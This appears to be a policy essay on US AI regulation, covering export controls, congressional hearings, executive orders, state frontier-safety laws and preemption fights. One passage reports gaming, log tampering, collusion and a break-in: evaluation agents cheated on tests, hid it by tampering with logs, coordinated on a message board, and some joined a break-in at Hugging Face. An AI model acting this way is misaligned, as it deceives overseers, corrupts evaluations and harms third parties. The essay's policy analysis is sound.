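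Supporters of thresholds can reply that the most capable models will keep getting bigger, so a fixed threshold will still cover them. That is a good answer if the danger comes mainly from whichever model is the most advanced, but not for biological weapons, because the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous stays the same as newer models improve.

Efficiency weakens export controls less, because both sides benefit from it. After an 18-month ban, the same yearly doubling in efficiency would let a Chinese developer match today's models with about 35 per cent of the computing power they need now. But American companies would have the better algorithms as well as better chips, so China might reach today's American level and still be behind. The controls may therefore be enough if their purpose is to preserve a lead, but they can't keep a particular dangerous ability out of China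 for long.

Opponents also argue that the controls will help China's chip industry, because Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other domestic companies, which then have more money to improve their products. China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, but the controls guarantee them customers. The MATCH Act is partly a response to this problem. It would restrict the sale and servicing of the foreign machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. This approach depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose the business. Negotiators have already replaced the bill's complete ban on ASML servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement for American permission.

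Export controls cost some companies more than others. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 chips it had licences for, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. A ban on Blackwell chips would therefore cost Nvidia possible future sales in one of the world's largest markets, rather than current sales. Chipmakers use revenue from such sales to fund their next designs.

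## The turn to innovation in 2025

Export controls suited the mood in Washington in 2025 much better than licences did. According to a common account, Congress's main concern shifted from making AI safe in 2023 to staying ahead of China in 2025. Adam Thierer, a critic of broad AI regulation who testified at several hearings in 2025, called the change a "vibe shift" in the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*. If this account is right, different people testified in 2025, the hearings covered different subjects, and different bills advanced. The first two claims are mostly true. The third is much weaker, because the most notable AI law of 2025 restricted a harmful use of AI, and Congress failed to pass the measure that the innovation camp wanted most.

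### Who testified

Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists all 21 witnesses and labels seven of them as academics. Three of the seven (Marcus, Russell and Bengio) were scientists, and the others worked on law, journalism or policy. All three scientists appeared at the first two hearings, and the subcommittee called no university scientists to the remaining four. University scientists had therefore stopped appearing, at least before this subcommittee, about eighteen months before Trump returned to office.

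The best-known hearing of 2025 had no academic witnesses. On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. House committees also relied on companies and think tanks. Akin's *House E&C Convenes Hearing on the Future of AI Technology* lists executives from the memory-chip maker Micron and the data company Scale AI among the witnesses at an Energy and Commerce hearing in April. In May one of that committee's panels heard from the US Chamber of Commerce and Thierer, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists a trade association president and two think tank researchers as witnesses.

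| Hearings | Witnesses | From universities | University scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, six hearings, 2023 and 2024 | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| House Energy and Commerce, April 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| House Energy and Commerce, 21 May 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| House Oversight, 17 September 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The table makes the change look larger than it was, because it compares different committees. Senate Commerce oversees industry and would probably have invited executives in any year. These four hearings are also a small part of those Congress held in 2025. A proper count would cover every committee. POPVOX's *Senate Witness Explorer* would help, because it extracts witnesses' names from the official records. But those records can take many months to appear, and the House would need a separate count.

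Several university researchers testified in 2025, though rarely on the dangers that had worried Russell and Bengio. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, spoke in April at a House hearing on the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, discussed chatbots with another House panel. Academics do not always favour regulation. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) records that Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued in September for federal law to override state AI rules.

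When Congress returned to the subject of dangerous AI in 2026, it heard from different experts. On 30 September a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee under Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes five witnesses, of whom only Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, came from a university. Three others, Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, led small research organisations. Apollo had launched publicly only two months before Russell testified in 2023. At that time, senators who wanted independent technical advice had to look mostly to universities, but by 2026 they could ask people who tested frontier models full-time.

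Sanders also arranged a closed briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Afterwards Tegmark publicly called for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), a comparison Marcus had also made in 2023. A closed briefing may persuade senators better than a hearing because nobody is performing for the cameras, but it leaves no transcript, so ideas are harder to trace later.

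### What the hearings were about

The first three Judiciary hearings were about rules, principles for regulation, and legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on May 8, 2025, titled "Winning the AI Race", was about "removing regulatory barriers", according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). A House hearing in June covered current uses of AI in communications, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025). Another dealt with AI in the federal government, and members there wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles, according to the R Street Institute's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence*.

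Much of this followed from the November 2024 election. Republicans won the Senate, so Cruz replaced Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee and Blumenthal lost his subcommittee chairmanship. Since chairs largely control hearing topics and witnesses, the topics and witnesses could have changed even if no member had changed their mind about AI.

Democrats also talked about a race. Cantwell told the May hearing that she was "all for winning" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). The Commerce Committee's press release on her remarks makes the same point. She also complained that the committee had approved seven AI bills in 2024 that stalled at the end of the year, and suggested that Cruz had not been ready to negotiate.

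Talk of rivalry also predated 2025. Leach found it throughout the 2023 and 2024 hearings, where Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Even Blumenthal told Russell and Bengio that he did not expect a pause, because companies were in a "gold rush". In June 2023, an opening statement in Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on AI Advancing Innovation in the National Interest* described China's state investment in AI and asked for safeguards "without overregulation". In 2025 this argument became more prominent and appeared in the titles of the hearings.

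Altman's position changed more than most senators' did. In 2023 he had asked for licences, but in May 2025 he said that requiring developers to get approval before releasing their systems would be "disastrous". Cantwell then asked all four executives whether the country needed standards from NIST, the federal standards agency. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said they could be helpful but weren't needed (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Thierer thought the change of president had probably encouraged companies to ask for less regulation. By September 2026 OpenAI was again calling for mandatory national safety rules, and Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify.

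### The White House sets the direction

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order in January 2025, Trump signed a new one that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order required agencies to review their actions under the old one and undo any that conflicted with the new policy, and it called for an action plan within 180 days. In February, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

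The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs, and recommends more than 90 actions, including speeding up permits for data centres, exporting more American AI to allies and removing rules that hold up the use of AI. It does not propose licensing or compulsory testing for frontier models.

Several of the plan's recommendations would nevertheless have pleased the professors. It called for research on interpretability and on keeping AI under control, for government evaluation of frontier models' national security risks, and for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a dangerous virus. Bengio had wanted much more money for this kind of work. The plan set no budget for it and let developers refuse an evaluation, so these recommendations placed very little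 burden on the industry.

Cruz introduced the congressional counterpart, the SANDBOX Act, on 10 September 2025. A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product while officials suspend some of the usual rules. Under the bill, a company would tell the White House science office which federal rule was hindering it, what benefits it expected and how it would manage the risks. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond, and if it didn't, it would be presumed to have no objection. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

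Cruz's bill would let a company ask for permission to ignore a rule, which is almost the reverse of Russell's plan to make companies get permission to operate. It would do little for the developers of frontier models, because hardly any federal rules applied specifically to them. It would mainly benefit companies using AI in strictly regulated fields such as medicine, banking and aviation. A sandbox can also produce useful evidence if officials watch what happens to the people affected. For example, a company that tests an AI diagnosis tool on 10,000 patients under supervision may learn things that no laboratory test would show.

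### Which bills moved

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it, and only two House members voted against it. The law shows that Cruz, who chaired the "Winning the AI Race" hearing, would regulate a harm when he could point to its victims, though it does not address rogue AI.

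Hawley also held a hearing on chatbots in September 2025, where parents described how their children had harmed or killed themselves after long conversations with AI companions. He and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the following month. They had introduced their testing bill, S. 2938, nineteen days after the SANDBOX Act, so both bills reached level 3 in the same month. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate that year.

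Research and infrastructure bills moved through committee more easily than frontier safety bills. No frontier safety bill had got as far as an AI laboratory network bill by Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. After a later Commerce hearing with a mostly industry panel, Budd's bill was on its way to the Senate floor, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*.

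### The case for moving fast

Cruz and his allies argued mainly that the United States is in a race with China, that safety rules address speculative harms, and that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Each argument has some merit, but none supports leaving frontier developers unregulated.

People mean different things by the AI race. Su told senators that American companies had to "run faster", which suggests that whoever builds the best systems will win. Smith said that the main factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If he is right, some rules could help American companies, because a foreign hospital may prefer a model that has passed a respected test. That may be one reason he wanted NIST standards. Under either view of the race, a rule that delayed training by a year would hurt, while one that required accident reports would have little effect.

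American technology companies have used this argument since well before ChatGPT. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The same article criticises Anthropic's leaders for presenting AI safety as a contest with adversaries, which it says encourages acceleration rather than regulation. The argument may still be true, but the companies making it benefit from it, so senators should expect to hear it whether or not China is close behind.

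At the September 2026 hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. His argument is convincing for chatbots and public networks but weaker for secret military work, where Beijing might accept risks to catch up.

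Thierer wrote that innovators should not be "guilty until proven innocent of hypothetical future harms". He preferred best practices, transparency and targeted liability. This was a reasonable position in early 2025, when most of the evidence for loss of control came from laboratory tests. Its weakness is that a severe accident is hypothetical until it happens, so a legislature that waits for proof cannot prevent the first one.

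The break-in at Hugging Face tested Thierer's approach in practice. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Trump had also said that month that existing powers were enough. Ohm told Liu that existing laws may well apply but would produce years of confusing cases. Criminal law usually depends on a person's intent, and an AI agent may do something nobody intended. Ohm wanted developers to be strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

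The argument about costs is that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a rule costs $2 million a year whatever a company's size, a company earning $10 million loses a fifth of its revenue, while one earning $13 billion loses about 0.015 per cent. Cruz told the May hearing that Biden's order had inspired state bills that threatened start-ups with heavy costs. He pointed to Europe, whose firms received only 6 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups. He also noted that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that America's is now over 50 per cent larger.

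Cruz's comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than he suggested. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and most of its requirements did not yet apply when he spoke, so it can't explain a gap that had been growing for decades. Older European privacy rules may have contributed. But Cruz himself attributed nearly all of America's extra growth to technology and shale, and light regulation of software did nothing for shale drilling. The FRONTIER Act's tiers also address much of the argument about costs.

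Cruz's favourite precedent was the Clinton administration's light regulation of the internet, especially the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That act included Section 230, the liability protection that Hawley and Blumenthal had tried to deny to AI companies in 2023. The internet boomed under the act, as Cruz said, but many senators of both parties now think Congress gave internet companies too much protection and has found it very hard to take back.

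### Safety returns in 2026

The White House acted first, when Trump issued an order on voluntary reviews of AI models at the start of June 2026. The government could learn much more by examining a model itself than from the test results Biden had demanded, but only if the company agreed. Companies may have found it harder to refuse after the Commerce Department issued an export order against Anthropic ten days later.

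The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July. Painter's testimony, as Liu reports it, describes its scale better than the early accounts did. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days hiding it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the attack on Hugging Face as an "offshoot" of this larger effort.

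In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff, and included members who seldom pushed hard on AI. Most were Democrats. But Cruz, who in May 2025 had compared government guidance on AI to "something out of Orwell", talked on television about his own bill on catastrophic risks.

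The bill lost momentum within weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. Four days later, Thune said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming America's position in the AI race. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The same day, Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said he was "frustrated" that any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

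Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was a prominent campaign issue, but according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, it did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Safety bills will therefore have friendlier committee chairs, but voters did not give Democrats a clear mandate on AI.

John Hickenlooper, the newly re-elected Colorado Democrat who cosponsored the 2024 bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law, tried to make AI a test for his party's next leader. In a letter of 19 November, he asked Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen for a plan on the first day of the new Congress (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He said the plan should support outside evaluation of models, reduce cyber and biological risks and hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning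 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human control. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) describes his policy as competing with China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes.

The letter also proposes a select committee on AI, a panel that the Senate sets up for one subject. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan one in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Such a committee could build up expertise and hold regular hearings, perhaps with university scientists among the witnesses. Its other powers would depend on the resolution that creates it. Some select committees, such as the Senate's intelligence committee, can approve bills, while others only investigate. Hickenlooper wrote that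 his would "complement" the existing committees, which suggests that Commerce and Judiciary would still handle their bills and could still block them.

Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. That would let them choose every committee chair, but it is four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate and, if every senator votes, eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto. A safety bill would still need support from Republicans like Hawley and Cruz, and probably Trump's signature.

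### Scientists or events

Supporters of the new bills mostly cited recent events. More than a dozen organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to demand binding government standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), bases its argument on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on whistleblowers, and does not mention the testimony of 2023. Sanders, Casar and Lieu had also cited recent accidents when they announced their bills.

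Interest in AI safety had started to return before the summer, so that summer's events can't fully explain it. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, and the House discussion draft and Trump's order on voluntary reviews came about a month before the news. These measures must have had another cause, most likely the models' growing abilities.

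The 2023 testimony most plausibly influenced Congress through Hawley and Blumenthal. They had listened to all three professors, and they kept writing AI safety bills in 2025, when their party leaders had little interest. But they had held the hearings because they already cared about AI safety, so they might have persisted without Russell or Bengio. The members who joined them in September 2026 were mostly responding to something more recent.

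Scientists also played a part in the events. Coxon and Hubinger are researchers, and Congress responded more widely to them than to earlier warnings from inside the companies. They had an advantage over the professors, because a company researcher who resigns gives up a well-paid job and can describe what colleagues believe in private. METR's staff turned a mass of computer logs into an account senators could follow. Without their work, OpenAI's incident might have looked like an ordinary software fault.

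The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a crisis creates a brief opportunity for legislation, and that lawmakers then turn to proposals already prepared. On this view, researchers matter because they keep ideas in circulation until a crisis comes. In September 2026 several bills were ready, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but the Senate leaders' own text was not ready, and they failed to agree on one before members went home to campaign.

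## State laws and the fight over preemption

While Congress debated AI safety, California passed a law on it in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws require much less than Russell, Bengio and Marcus asked for, but Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Some of its members want a federal law that would override the state ones.

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. When states have already acted, it has three main choices:

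- A *federal floor* sets a minimum, and states may demand more. The minimum wage works this way.
- A *federal ceiling* sets the only standard, and states may not add to it. Federal approval of high-risk medical devices works roughly like this.
- A *moratorium* stops states from regulating even though no federal rule replaces theirs. In 1998 Congress used one to stop states from introducing taxes on internet access.

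Suppose a federal law gave AI developers 72 hours to report a serious accident and Illinois wanted to require reports within 24. Illinois could enforce its shorter deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Under a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal reporting rule, developers might not have to report the accident to anyone.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as large modifications of such models. A developer would have had duties at three stages:

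1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

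Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes a model committed with little supervision.

SB 1047's ban on risky releases was stronger than anything in the FRONTIER Act outside its emergency powers, but it did not require developers to get a licence. The developer would judge the risk first, and the attorney general could sue if he disagreed. An early version of the bill came closer to creating an agency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a new state entity to oversee the development of these models. By August only a nine-member board remained, with two seats for academics, and it would have approved regulations rather than models.

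SB 1047 also covered computing power inside the United States, which Congress has mostly not regulated. A cloud company would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to shut the job down.

The shutdown duty looks like Russell's termination obligation, and it covered copies of the model, but only those "controlled by a developer". If a model copied itself to a stranger's server, the developer would no longer control that copy, so the duty would not apply. Russell had wanted an off-switch for exactly that case. The limit was reasonable because nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Without it, the bill would have made open release of large models practically illegal.

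### What the scientists did for SB 1047

Scientists' involvement is better documented for SB 1047 than for any bill in Congress, because several campaigned for it. Bengio publicly called the bill a major step towards what he had recommended to legislators. In August 2024 he, Russell, Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They complained that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Russell had made a similar comparison between AI companies and restaurants in 2023.

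The bill passes the resemblance test, at least for audits, the off-switch and oversight of computing. It also passes the sequence test, because Wiener published his first outline in September 2023, seven weeks after Russell and Bengio testified to the Senate. The evidence on credit is mixed. Wiener publicised the scientists' support, but an endorsement of a finished bill doesn't show who shaped it, and Bengio's remark is his own claim about his influence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens its summary with a quotation from a letter by current and former employees of AI companies, rather than with the scientists.

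If the bill drew on researchers' ideas, the most likely source is another group of researchers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of the bill's official sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill and often helps to develop it. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, runs the fund's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement that Bengio and Russell signed in 2023. Bengio and Russell's ideas may therefore have reached the bill through people they already worked with.

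Some of the bill's wording came from Biden's reporting order of October 2023. The bill defined a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected" by networks of over 100 gigabits per second, and the order had used the same unusual phrase. The bill's thresholds for clusters and training runs also matched the order's.

### The veto and SB 53

The state Senate first approved the bill 32 to 1. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in a risky setting.

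Scientists had been divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt university research and open-source developers, and she especially objected to its shutdown requirement. After the veto, Newsom asked her to co-lead an expert group on frontier models with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment.

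Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) praise the group's principles and cite its report. No other law discussed here credits university scientists as clearly, though the panel it credits was co-led by a critic of the vetoed bill, which Russell, Bengio and Hinton had supported. The findings also mention testimony to California's legislature, not to Congress. The official analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* names three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

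SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, despite Newsom's complaint about judging models by size. It dropped the off-switch, the ban on risky releases, the compulsory audit and the checks on cloud customers. The remaining requirements were mostly about disclosure. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Employees who assess these risks get protection against retaliation.

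The penalties shrank too. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earned every 40 minutes in 2025.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon weakened its own bill, the RAISE Act, to match. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required yearly outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

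Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the audit requirement and the release ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the amended law's requirements for safety plans and transparency reports are identical to California's.

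New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, that will run the scheme and can write rules, including extra reporting requirements. Developers will share all of the office's costs, so it won't have to compete for money in the state budget.

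Illinois revived the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, the act requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as under the FRONTIER Act, so the same doubts about independence apply.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
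|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's decision | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Starts | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
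| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same as California | The same as California |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Main penalty, at most | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

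### What survived from the 2023 proposals

| Proposal | In SB 1047 | In the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | A ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, with no approval step | A disclosure statement in New York and Illinois |
| Forbidden behaviours | None | None for models, though developers may not make misleading statements about risk |
| Off-switch and recall | A duty to be able to shut down, and court orders | Neither |
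| Public money for research | A plan for a public computing cluster, if funded | The same plan in California |
| Oversight of computing power | Checks on large cloud customers | None, apart from using compute to decide who is covered |

The disclosure statement is a form of registration and the closest thing to a licence in state law. New York and Illinois ask for names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day. Neither law has a provision letting officials reject a company because its models are dangerous.

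The research provision in California's SB 53 creates a group to plan CalCompute, a shared computing cluster for research on safe and fair AI. The provision takes effect only if the state funds it, and even then it requires only a plan. None of these state laws raises a score on the scale, because the scale measures progress in Congress.

### How state wording reached Congress

State laws supplied much of the text for the federal bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the frontier safety sections of the June discussion draft "borrow heavily" from California's and New York's laws and from the Illinois bill, then awaiting signature.

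The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk are the same as SB 53's. SB 53 also lists four crimes that a model might commit unsupervised: murder, assault, extortion and theft. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the same four, in the same order, in its summary of the federal bill. Both the Act and SB 53 say that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The Act's disclosure statement closely follows New York's, and its auditing rules follow those of Illinois, including the ban on tying auditors' pay to their results.

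Part of this wording goes back to SB 1047, which referred to a model acting with limited "human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 53 kept those five words, the minimum for a match in Lerner's study of financial laws. The federal summary shortens the phrase to "human oversight".

The professors may have influenced Congress through California legislation, because they helped make SB 1047 prominent and its failure led to SB 53. But most of their proposals were dropped in the process. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and licensed verifiers are closer to what they proposed, and the three state laws contain no equivalent. Virginia had passed a law on independent verifiers, but it only required officials to study the idea.

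### The moratorium and the December order

The first serious attempt at preemption came in May 2025, before any of the three laws existed, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI describes the moratorium as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". By December 2026, no federal bill on frontier safety had passed either chamber.

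In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills. He then agreed on a five-year version with Blackburn, who was worried about Tennessee's protections for musicians and children. The deal collapsed within a day or so, and Blackburn proposed striking the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

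That margin overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once he had clearly lost, and many senators were defending state laws on child safety or deepfakes, not on frontier models. Still, the vote had large consequences for frontier safety, because the House version would have kept California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their frontier model laws before 2035.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, but Republican negotiators left it out (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws.

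A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order depended on winning lawsuits or frightening states out of regulating AI. The lawsuits would be difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state law is not invalid just because it imposes costs on companies elsewhere. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

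In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens". On the same day, Senate Republicans proposed pairing preemption with an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The programme has the same name as the one in S. 2938. Supporters of preemption were now offering some federal oversight in return.

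### From a ceiling to a floor

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 proposed a bigger exchange of federal rules for limits on state laws. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, meaning anything a developer does before deployment. They could still have regulated how people use AI. The federal rules on safety plans and verifiers would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to revisit both the rules and the limits on states.

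Roll Call quoted a document from Trahan's office saying that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish this from preemption. It would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

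The FRONTIER Act was narrower when its sponsors introduced it in July. According to Trahan's summary, section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for people who use or deploy AI, protections for minors or states' own purchasing rules. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but all three were already law by then, which leaves unclear whether states could keep enforcing duties they had imposed before the Act. California's whistleblower protections might also survive, because they aren't among the three areas.

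Trahan's 19 November plan for an updated Act replaces this ceiling with a floor, and the SAFE AI Act outline of the same day also lets states go further. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, led by Matt Schruers, was making the industry's case against this approach. It isn't clear that Trahan's Republican partners will accept the change. Obernolte has long argued for preemption and supported the 2025 moratorium.

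| Measure | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in return | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Bars most AI laws for ten years | None | Passed the House, struck by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None | Issued, but cannot repeal a state law |
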